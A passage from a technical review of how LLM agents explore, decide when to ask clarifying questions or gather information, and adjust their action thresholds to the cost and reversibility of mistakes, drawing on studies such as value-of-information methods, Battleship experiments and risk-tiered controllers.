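Training only for exploration improved task success considerably, even though the agent never practised a task, but training only on tasks improved it much more. Training on both added another 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, even when the agent did not explore before starting a task. Exploring first added a further 2.2 or 2.3 points, which is a small gain for up to 100 extra steps if the agent has only one task to do. Exploring first would make more sense if many tasks shared one set of notes.

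Some of the benefit seems to come from better reactions to failure. Among failed runs, agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with the mixed training repeated an action 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of errors. But the mixture has to favour tasks. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded directly on 90.5% of tasks when trained with five task runs per exploration run, 84.6% with tasks only, and 79.5% with five exploration runs per task run.

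Coverage rewards an agent for finding more things, whether or not they are useful, so a drawer that no task involves counts as much as the only working stove. Schmied and colleagues' bonus for trying new bandit options has the same limitation, though with ten options the agent has less to waste time on. Ye and colleagues also point out that real environments are often too large to explore in advance.

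### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what the developer must be able to provide.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Repeated attempts | Extra work when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB numbers in the prompt | A numerical reward after every choice | Many choices among the same options | A program that keeps the statistics |
| Posterior sampling | Results that can rule out guesses | Several attempts in the same environment | Calls to sample a guess and update the belief |
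| Model proposes candidates | None to propose, a reward to choose among them | Many trials of the candidates | One call at the start, then a bandit algorithm |
| Imitation of UCB | Recorded choices by a good algorithm | Only to make the recordings | None |
| LaMer | Success or failure of each attempt | The same task, restarted after a failure | Further attempts and reflections |
| Exploration reward | A list of things to discover, for training | Many training runs in a simulator | Optional exploration before the task |

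A coding agent in a test environment can meet many of these conditions. It can restore the files, run the tests again and use the number of passing tests as a reward. An agent that negotiates with a supplier can't restart the conversation and may not learn the outcome for months. It could still use a skill it learned in simulation, but the evidence that these skills carry over comes mostly from other games and simulated households.

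When attempts can't be repeated, asking a model for several options before acting is the least demanding method, because generating options requires no reward. A person or program must still choose among them, and Harris and Slivkins's results suggest using a simple statistical method for this if numerical data is available. An agent can also explore without rewards before the task begins, but it must be able to try things without doing damage. Ye and colleagues' agents opened drawers and picked up objects in a simulation, where a wrong action used up only a step.

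## When should an agent stop gathering information and act?

An agent should stop when no remaining check or question would, on average, improve its decision enough to justify the time and resources it takes. A small model can apply this rule almost perfectly in a simple game if it is given the relevant probabilities. Without those probabilities, models tend to follow a fixed habit, such as always testing first. In conversation, the same model may ask needless questions about a clear request and too few about an ambiguous one.

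### The value of information

The value of information is the expected result of deciding after learning something, minus the expected result of deciding now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for an agent that is unsure what its user wants. The agent's belief $b$ gives a probability $b(\theta)$ to each possibility $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if $\theta$ is true. Acting now is worth

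$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

A question $q$ has several possible answers $y$, and each would change the belief to some $b_y$. The value of asking is

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The agent should ask a question if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the downside of asking. *ToolGate* (2026) applies the same rule to tool calls and credits it to Howard (1966).

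A question isn't worth asking before an action if no answer could change that action. Suppose only one flight fits a user's dates, and the user will choose a seat later. If the agent asked now whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat, it would learn something new, but it would book the same flight either way.

The same information is more valuable when more depends on the decision. Dong and colleagues tested agents on guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and on diagnosing a disease, worth 10. If a question would raise the chance of being right from 80% to 90%, it would raise the expected score by 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the diagnosis. If asking deducts 0.5 points, the agent should ask only about the diagnosis. A single confidence threshold can't produce this behavior, because the agent is equally confident in both cases.

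Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities and generate the user's possible replies. Across the two guessing tasks, flight recommendation, and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives included confidence thresholds, which must be retuned for every task and cost.

It is hard to check afterwards whether a particular call or question was worthwhile because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run doesn't show what would have happened without the call.

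### Three boxes

Ding and colleagues use a puzzle called Pandora's box to study the decision to stop gathering information. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows the boxes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of holding it. It can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1.

Guessing the first box at once is worth 0.5. If the agent checks that box instead, it finds the prize half the time and collects $g$. Otherwise the other two boxes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can then guess, with a 60% chance of being right, or make a second check, which is certain to locate the prize but costs another factor of $g$. Checking first is therefore worth

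$$g\,\big(0.5+0.5\max(0.6,\,g)\big)$$

| $g$ | Guess now | Check first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Check |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Guess |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Guess |

The two choices are equal at $g\approx0.618$.

In their main text, Ding and colleagues give a simpler rule: guess if the highest probability exceeds $g$, and otherwise check. At $g=0.55$ this rule gives the wrong answer, because 0.5 is below 0.55 and yet guessing is worth more. The algorithm in their appendix is exact. If $q$ is the highest probability and $V'$ is the value of the game once that box turns out to be empty, the agent should guess when

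$$q\ge g\,\big(q+(1-q)V'\big)$$

Since $V'$ is at most 1, the right side is at most $g$. It is therefore always right to guess when the top probability is above $g$, but with three or more boxes it can also be right to guess at a lower probability. With two boxes the simple rule is exact, because finding one empty reveals where the prize is. Ding and colleagues scored models against the exact algorithm, so the simple rule doesn't affect their results.

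The algorithm considers every later check, which is impossible in most real tasks. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, as if the agent had to act right after the next answer. For the three boxes, looking only one check ahead barely changes when the agent stops checking, which is when $g$ falls below 0.625 instead of 0.618.

Looking one step ahead fails when two facts are useful only together. Suppose the right command depends on whether two computers run the same version of a program, and each is equally likely to run version 1 or version 2. Learning only one version still leaves the agent with a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so an agent that looks one step ahead would give each check a value of zero and guess, even though checking both would identify the right command.

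### Supplying the probabilities

Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 100 three-box puzzles, varying the probabilities and $g$. The table shows how often the model's play matched the exact algorithm's, with and without written reasoning.

| Setup | Optimal play | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
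| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Exact algorithm | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can do the calculation once it has the probabilities. It isn't a fair measure of better reasoning, because without the probabilities an agent could play optimally only by luck. In one puzzle, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and $g$ was 0.2. With reasoning, the model calculated that guessing the second box was worth 0.68 and checking it first only 0.192, so it guessed. Without reasoning, it checked the least likely box and then the most likely one, and after two checks it could earn at most 0.04.

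Real tasks seldom come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, estimates them first and adds them to the prompt. The researchers tested it on two tasks, again with Qwen3-8B.

The first task used PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. The model could answer at once or retrieve a document first, but retrieving multiplied its reward by a factor $g$ between 0.1 and 0.65. Retrieving gives a higher expected reward if $g$ times the chance of being right with the document exceeds the chance of being right without it. The model got about 58% of answers right when it always retrieved, so at $g=0.5$ it should retrieve whenever its chance of being right without the document is below 29%.

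The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. It answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly without retrieval, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.84. An agent that relied on this stated confidence would hardly ever retrieve. Isotonic regression on past answers reduced the ECE to 0.029.

Supplying the corrected probabilities raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, without further training. Always retrieving earned 0.213, and never retrieving earned 0.226. By a rough calculation from these figures, a rule that retrieved whenever $g$ was above 0.39, regardless of the question, would have earned about 0.26. The model earned more than this even without the probabilities, so its choices seem to have depended partly on which questions it could answer.

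The second task was the earlier problem of reading a data file in an unknown format. The file's name gives clues. For example, "tsv" makes tab separators more likely. A small separate model was trained to estimate the probabilities of possible formats from the name. The agent could test one feature of the format or run its code based on a guess about the format, and either action reduced the reward.

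After RL on the same tasks, the agent with probabilities earned a reward of 0.268 and the one without them earned 0.259. The agent without probabilities always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whether the penalty for running the code was half or four times the penalty for a test. The agent with probabilities tested first more often when the penalty for running the code was high.

The gain was statistically significant only when the penalty for running the code was no higher than the penalty for a test. When the code penalty is high, testing first is usually right, so a fixed habit of doing so does little harm. A simple rule that used the same probabilities and always ran the code first did about as well as the trained agent, except where the code penalty was highest. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the probabilities rather than from weighing them against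 penalties.

The probabilities also have to be good. Replacing them with equal odds for every format lowered the reward to 0.251, slightly below the reward of the agent given no probabilities. Probabilities that put 95% on a wrong option lowered it to 0.203.

### Questions and shots in Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied the choice between asking and acting with a version of Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. A player called the Captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. Grand and colleagues recorded games by 42 people and compared them with games in which Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o or GPT-5 was the Captain.

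They then let a program take over parts of the Captain's job. The program keeps a large sample of boards that fit the shots so far, and gives more weight to those that fit the answers. It can help in three ways:

- Questions: the model proposes up to ten, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- Moves: the program fires at the square most likely to contain a ship, judging by the weighted boards.
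- Choice: the program asks a question if the best chance of a hit afterwards, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the best chance now. If a question would raise that chance from 0.5 to 0.6, it asks, because 0.57 is more than 0.5.

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the board, measured in bits. If the answer should be "yes" with probability $p$, and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, then

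$$\text{EIG}=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon)$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Grand and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. A question with an even chance of "yes" then gains 0.53 bits, and one with a 10% chance gains 0.21. A question whose answer the Captain could already work out gains nothing. To calculate $p$, the program turns each question into Python code and runs it on the sampled boards.

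The table gives each Captain's average score over 54 games. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Help with questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Help with moves | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Help with questions and moves | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
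| Help with all three | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

People scored 0.615. Grand and colleagues compared games played on the same boards. Llama-4-Scout beat people 82% of the time with full help, up from 8% without help. With full help, it also beat GPT-5 67% of the time, at about 1% of the cost.

Most of this gain has little to do with asking questions. A program that asked none and always fired at the square most likely to contain a ship scored 0.614, the same as people who asked about eight questions per game. A computer can easily keep track of thousands of possible boards, which is hard for a person to do. The approach also needs a program that can generate possible boards. That program is simple to write for Battleship, but an equivalent would be harder to write for most office work.

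Better questions alone nearly doubled Llama-4-Scout's average information gain, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits per question, but raised its score by only 0.026. The model apparently couldn't use the answers to choose good shots.

Help with the choice between asking and shooting added another 0.023 to the score for Llama-4-Scout and 0.029 for GPT-4o. Asking questions carried no penalty, so the models had no reason to leave any unused, and both asked almost all 15. The program's main effect was to spread the questions over the game, whereas Llama-4-Scout alone tended to ask them all at the start. The experiment is therefore a better test of when to ask than of when to stop asking.

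In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to choosing questions by information gain, the amount of uncertainty an answer removes, because it also counts facts that make no difference to the task. In the flight example, the seat question could gain a full bit and still have no value. In Battleship, information gain and value mostly agree, because almost any fact about the ships' positions helps the Captain aim.

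### Missing details in tool calls

An agent can use a tool's definition to find what information a call is missing. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide what to ask the user. Its method, SAGE-Agent, lists the calls that would fit the request and gives each setting a probability. A setting that the user specified gets 1, and one with $n$ possible values remaining gets $1/n$. The probability of a call is the product of its settings' probabilities.

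Suppose a user asks an agent to "call Alex from work", and the contact list has two people named Alex but only one with a work number. Only that contact fits the request, so the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex the user means. If the user wants to text Maya, who has two numbers, each number has a 0.5 probability of being the right one, and asking may be worthwhile.

The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the best call $c$:

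$$\text{EVPI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max_c\pi(c\mid q,r)\big]-\max_c\pi(c)$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the probability of call $c$ and $r$ is the user's reply. This is the value of information when the right call is worth 1 and every other call is worth 0. Suppose a user asks to book a room but doesn't specify the floor or the hour. There are three possible floors and four possible hours, so there are twelve possible calls, each equally likely with probability 1/12. Asking for the hour leaves three possible calls and raises the highest probability to 1/3, a gain of 0.25. Asking for the floor leaves four and raises it to 1/4, a gain of 0.17, so the agent should ask for the hour first.

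The formula treats all allowed values as equally likely. If a setting has two allowed values and 95% of users want the default, a question about it is worth only 0.05, but the formula gives it 0.5. The method also penalizes a question only when the agent has already asked about that setting, so the first question about each setting carries no penalty.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyBench, a set of tasks such as editing documents, trading shares and booking travel, with a language model playing the user. The table shows results with GPT-4o. Each cell gives the share of tool calls that were entirely correct, then the average number of questions per task.

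| Agent | Ambiguous requests | Fully specified requests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% / 2.68 | 61.2% / 2.15 |
| Questions chosen by information gain | 45.6% / 3.42 | 67.0% / 2.94 |
| Prompt that includes the tools' definitions | 55.7% / 2.56 | 68.1% / 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% / 1.39 | 71.7% / 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent got slightly more calls right than the best alternative and asked about half as many questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, its lead on ambiguous requests was smaller, 54.6% to 52.5%. In a smaller test, penalizing repeated questions reduced their number by 18% to 27% and hardly changed the other results, which means many of the questions had been redundant.

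All four agents asked questions nearly as often when the request was complete as when it was ambiguous. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when none was needed. It asked fewer questions overall, but improved much less at telling which requests needed them.

Suri and colleagues also used these probabilities in training. The model had to choose between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. It received a larger reward for a tool call if one call was clearly the most likely, and for a question if none was. Accuracy on When2Call, a test of this choice, rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.7% to 62.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. With ordinary RL, it reached 55.0% for the 3B model and 45.1% for the 7B model. These figures are from the best of three training runs and apply when the model responds to the request. Training barely improved accuracy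 when the test instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options.

### Agents that ask too little

ClarifyBench mostly exposes needless questions. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for the opposite error, failing to ask necessary ones. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure using only features that it shares with something better known. The agent can search the web, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who knows the distinguishing details.

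GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly. It got 67.9% right when the prompt included the missing details, so its main difficulty was obtaining them. It did better when it could ask but not search (25.2%) than when it could do both, perhaps because the search results supported the better-known answer.

GPT-5 rarely used its chances to ask. In a test with 50 of the questions, it asked an average of 1.14 questions with a limit of 5 rounds and 1.90 with a limit of 20, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. Forcing it to ask at least eight questions before answering doubled its accuracy to 40%.

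Asking more questions doesn't help an agent that asks the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its rounds but got only 7.1% of the answers right. Deng and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by cause. They attributed 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to answering after too little interaction, and 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's to choosing the wrong candidate despite having asked and searched.

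The benchmark can't measure how well an agent recognizes ambiguity, because all its questions are ambiguous and an agent that always asked would never lose points for it. Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking.

In InteractComp, where every task required asking a question, GPT-4o asked about one for every two tasks. In ClarifyBench, the basic GPT-4o agent asked more than two per task when the request was already complete. The tasks and prompts differ too much for an exact comparison, but how often the model asked seems to have depended more on the setup than on the information it needed.

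One remedy is to separate the decision to ask from the rest of the work. *Ask or Assume* tested this on software problems with details removed from their descriptions. One agent looked for missing information and another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, significantly more than a single agent did. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) scores uncertainty about the user's wishes separately, as Matsnev's method does, and the agent then chooses whether to ask the user, check with a tool or act.

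### What a needless question costs

If the user can easily correct a mistake, acting first is often better than asking. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what the user wants, success is worth 1, and a question costs 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9. If correcting a wrong result also costs 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. In general, if the agent is right with probability $p$, and either a question or a correction would settle the matter, asking is better only if

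$$\text{cost of a question}<(1-p)\times\text{cost of a correction}$$

In this example, the question is worth asking only if a correction would mean a loss greater than 0.33. A badly worded draft rarely causes the user that much loss, but an action the user cannot undo may cause far more.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an agent called REVOIR. It lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and estimates how good the result would be. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning agents adapted less well, and generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

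On ADAPT, a set of household tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. REVOIR also drafts several actions and picks the one it rates highest, so its advantage may not come entirely from asking better questions.

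The weakest part of all these calculations is the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues set a fixed penalty per question, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user choose it, and Suri and colleagues penalize only repetition. Their tests used simulated users, who don't get annoyed or step away. For a real user, the burden of a question also depends on timing. A question that takes ten seconds to answer while the user is watching can delay the work overnight if the agent asks it just after the user has gone to bed.

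## How should the cost of a mistake change what an agent does?

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer an agent should be before it acts. A wrong action can destroy files or send private data to a stranger, while a needless question takes a little of the user's time. A short formula gives the probability of success an agent needs before acting, but models from 2024 mostly failed to apply it when they also had a hard question to answer. The formula covers only the simplest case. In longer tasks, the best choice depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake and whether stepping in would change the outcome.

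### The threshold for acting

Suppose success is worth 1, a mistake costs $c$, and abstaining is worth 0. If an action succeeds with probability $p$, its expected utility is $p-(1-p)c$, so acting is better than abstaining when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a mistake costs three times what success earns ($c=3$), the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 0.75. The threshold is 0.2 if a mistake costs a quarter of what success earns, and 0.99 if it costs 99 times what success earns.

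A better alternative to acting also raises the threshold. If the agent can instead hand the task to a colleague, and doing so is worth $a$, the threshold becomes $(c+a)/(1+c)$. With $c=3$ and $a=0.6$, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9.

Lin and colleagues present an older version of this result, Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on systems that sort items into classes. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0, and declining to label has a loss of $\lambda$. The system should give its most probable label if that label's probability is at least $1-\lambda$. The two rules are the same because, compared with a success, abstaining loses 1 and a mistake loses $1+c$. Dividing both by $1+c$ gives $\lambda=1/(1+c)$, so the threshold $1-\lambda$ equals $c/(1+c)$.

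The threshold depends only on what the outcomes are worth, but an agent needs calibrated confidence to use it. If a mistake lost 8 points, the threshold would be 0.89, and GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfident answers in the audit described earlier would pass it and lose an average of 0.62 points each. Small errors in confidence matter more as the threshold approaches 1. At $c=99$, the threshold is 0.99, so an agent that states 0.995 for actions that succeed 98% of the time would take them and lose an average of one point each.

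### Averages and worst cases

Expected utility can rate two actions as equal even if one of them occasionally ends in disaster. Suppose an agent can free up disk space by compressing old files or by deleting them:

| Action | 90% of the time | 10% of the time | Average | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 6 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Delete | 10 | −40 | 5 | −40 |

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. If $q_u$ is the outcome that separates the worst share $u$ from the rest, then

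$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible outcome. At $\alpha=0.2$, compressing scores 1 and deleting scores −15.

An agent that maximizes CVaR instead of the average should act only when

$$p>1-\frac{\alpha}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.975. At a success rate of 0.975, the worst 100 of 1,000 attempts consist of 25 mistakes, which lose 75 in total, and 75 successes, which gain 75.

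A developer could get the same threshold from expected utility by setting the cost of a mistake at 39. CVaR is more useful when an action has many possible outcomes and no single number describes a mistake. But the worst 1% of 1,000 test runs is only ten runs, so estimates of CVaR are rough. CVaR also ignores everything outside the tail. At $\alpha=0.1$, it ranks an action that always loses 3 above compressing the files, which earns 5 on average. Whoever bears the consequences should decide how much weight the worst cases get, regardless of how the model itself weighs risk.

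### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a study submitted to ICLR 2026, tested whether models change their behaviour when the penalty for a wrong answer changes. Each prompt included a question with four options, the scoring rules and an instruction to score as high as possible. The rules stated the points for a right answer, for a wrong answer and for a refusal, and a refusal always earned 0.

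The table shows how often GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused. The science questions come from GPQA, a graduate-level question set. In the box game, one of four identical boxes holds a prize, so the chance of success is always 25%. Each range runs from the lowest refusal rate among the three models to the highest.

| Points if right / wrong | Threshold for answering | Refused science questions | Refused to open a box |
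|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Never worth it | 6–42% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | 5–22% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | 4–16% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 3–6% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1–2% | 0% |

On the science questions, the models answered far too often when the penalty for a mistake was high. This is clearest in the top row, where a right answer earned nothing and the models still answered most of the questions. They also refused too often when the penalty was low, though this was a much smaller problem because those refusals were rare. Every refusal in the last three rows was an error, since even a random guess has a positive expected score there.

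In the box game, 95 of 100 responses calculated an expected value, which shows that the models could do the calculation. In a sample of 100 responses to the science questions, only four did, all correctly. In one response to a question with a penalty of 8, a model put its confidence at 0.95 but still reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain, even though answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

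The study then split the decision into three separate calls to the model: one to answer the question, one to estimate the confidence in that answer, and one to decide whether to submit it under the stated penalty. The table shows the average score of six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. The six were the three models above and a smaller model from each of their families. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MedQA uses medical licensing questions.

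| Method | MMLU | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty not mentioned, no option to refuse | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
| Penalty stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

Running the steps in separate calls helped a great deal, but listing them in one prompt hardly helped. The gain from separate calls was smaller at a penalty of 4, where the average on MMLU rose from 0.23 with the penalty stated to 0.32 with separate calls. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better on GPQA with separate calls.

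A model that refused every question would score 0, which is higher than any of the six models scored on GPQA with any method in the table. Some of the gain from separate calls may therefore come from refusing more often. The stronger models were somewhat selective, though, about which of the easier questions they refused. With separate calls, GPT-4o scored 0.33 on MMLU and 0.48 on MedQA. A developer could improve the last step further by having a program do it using only the confidence and the formula $c/(1+c)$.

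### Why the chance of failure is not enough

The threshold compares acting with one fixed alternative. Two actions with the same chance of failure can call for different choices if the agent can undo only one of them. Lin and colleagues give the example of opening the wrong file and sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the cost of a mistake is 0.1 for the file and 20 for the email. The agent then needs a confidence of 0.09 to open the file and 0.95 to send the email. Its confidence in each is 0.90, so it should open the file and hold the email.

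Timing also matters when an action can't be undone. Waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but help is usually most useful before the agent acts, because even an accurate warning is of little use once the agent has sent an email.

Reversibility affects how much a failure costs. A separate question is whether anyone could prevent it. The intervention advantage measures how much better the expected result would be if someone or something stepped in. For an intervention $i$ and a run with history $h$, it is

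$$A_i(h)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid i,h]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h]$$

where $U$ is the utility of the result, after subtracting the cost of the intervention.

Suppose two runs each have an 18% chance of success if the agent continues. Success is worth 1, continuing uses 0.3 in time and computation, and handing the run to a stronger model uses 0.2. The stronger model could rescue run A 90% of the time, but run B only 5%.

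| Choice | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Hand over | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The system should hand over run A and quit run B, although both have the same chance of failure. No threshold on that chance can produce both choices, and recalibration wouldn't help because the two runs would still share a score. Under Chow's rule, abstaining has the same value in every case, so its advantage rises steadily with the risk of failure and a threshold is optimal.

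Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters with agents based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replayed runs in ALFWorld, the household simulation, up to a chosen point, and from there tried letting the agent continue, handing control to an idealized expert, and ending the run. They used the outcomes to train a controller that must choose among these options without trying them first.

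The comparison changed only the quantity the controller learned to predict, keeping its inputs and design fixed. The table shows the controller's regret, defined here as the average utility lost by not making the best of the three choices.

| What the controller learned to predict | Main test | Second test, mostly mid-run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
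| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility if the expert takes over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both utilities | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the result of the intervention removed most of the loss. The chance of failure was a poor guide, for the reason the two invented runs illustrate. Among cases with a predicted risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. A standard correction cut the calibration error of the agents' confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged.

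Testing with an idealized expert makes handovers look better than they usually are, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over. The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over fewer runs than the one that used the chance of failure (35% versus 48%), and more of its tasks succeeded (45% versus 37%). The benefit was smaller in a simulated science laboratory and small on mathematics and factual questions, where the available intervention was weaker. The method needs an environment that a developer can replay exactly, at least during training.

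Stepping in can do harm as well. If an intervention rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would fail and spoils a share $d$ of those that would succeed, and a share $f$ would fail without it, the success rate changes by

$$f\,r-(1-f)\,d$$

Suppose intervening rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed ($r=0.2$) and breaks 10% of those that would have succeeded ($d=0.1$). Intervening in every run then raises the success rate by 8 percentage points for an agent that fails 60% of the time, but lowers it by 4 points for one that fails 20% of the time. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that criticism from a language model during a run consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, and added only about 1 to 3 percentage points even in favourable cases. The paper recommends measuring $r$ and $d$ in a small pilot first.

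### Trying every action in a copied environment

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller that also takes irreversible errors into account. They worked in ToolSandbox, a simulation in which an agent uses tools and talks to a user. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the state of the environment and tried each permitted kind of action in its own copy: ask the user, search, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. After that one turn, the agent finished the task as it normally would. The result was 3,115 outcomes, each with a utility of

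$$y=s-\lambda k-\eta r$$

Here $s$ is the agent's success at the task, $k$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if there was a critical error, meaning the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorization. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the size of the two penalties.

A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to predict all three quantities for each permitted action. The controller picks the action with the highest predicted utility, and the main agent carries it out. If the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it returns control to the main agent for the rest of the task.

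The controller raised the overall ToolSandbox score by 0.058 for a Qwen3-4B agent, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B on 89 families of tasks it had not been trained on. Each family contains several variants of one task. These gains are uncertain. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the controller on about 20 different splits of the families, and most splits showed a gain. But the splits reused the same families, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the controller would help on new ones. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole families instead, the 95% intervals for the 4B and 8B agents' gains included zero.

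The rule for handing back control mattered more than the quality of the predictions. Without the rule, the controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the score was 0.071 lower than the agent's alone. With it, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034. Liu and colleagues also compared the controller with a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often, and could not establish that the learned choices were better.

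With the controller, critical errors became more common in every evaluation that reported them, even though the utility penalizes them. One possible reason is that the choice at any one step had little visible connection to critical errors in the training data. They followed 4.3% of the questions to the user and 3.7% of the irreversible actions. Many probably happened later, after the agent had resumed its usual behaviour. The labels were also unstable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

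### Stricter thresholds for riskier actions

A developer can assign each action to a risk tier in advance instead of learning from outcomes how serious errors are. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses four tiers in StepGate, a system in which a small model on the user's machine passes difficult steps to a larger one.

| Tier | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Search a calendar |
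| R1 | Small, reversible change | Save an email as a draft |
| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Send an email to someone outside the organization |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Delete a file permanently |

The tier depends on both the tool and the details of the call. For example, renaming a file in the user's own folder is R1, while sharing a file with an outsider is R2.

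The small model proposes each action, and a simple classifier estimates the chance that the action is wrong. StepGate executes the action if this chance is low, has the small model check or revise it if the chance is moderate, and passes the step to the larger model if it is high. Both cut-offs are lower for R2 and R3 actions. This is consistent with the basic threshold, under which an agent should act only if its chance of error is below $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the cost of a mistake. The limit is 0.5 when a mistake costs 1 and 0.1 when it costs 9. However, Younesi chose the cut-offs on validation data to send about 30% of steps to the larger model, rather than calculating them from such costs.

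The table shows results on 100 scripted office tasks, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the small model and Qwen2.5-7B as the larger one.

| Method | Actions by the larger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
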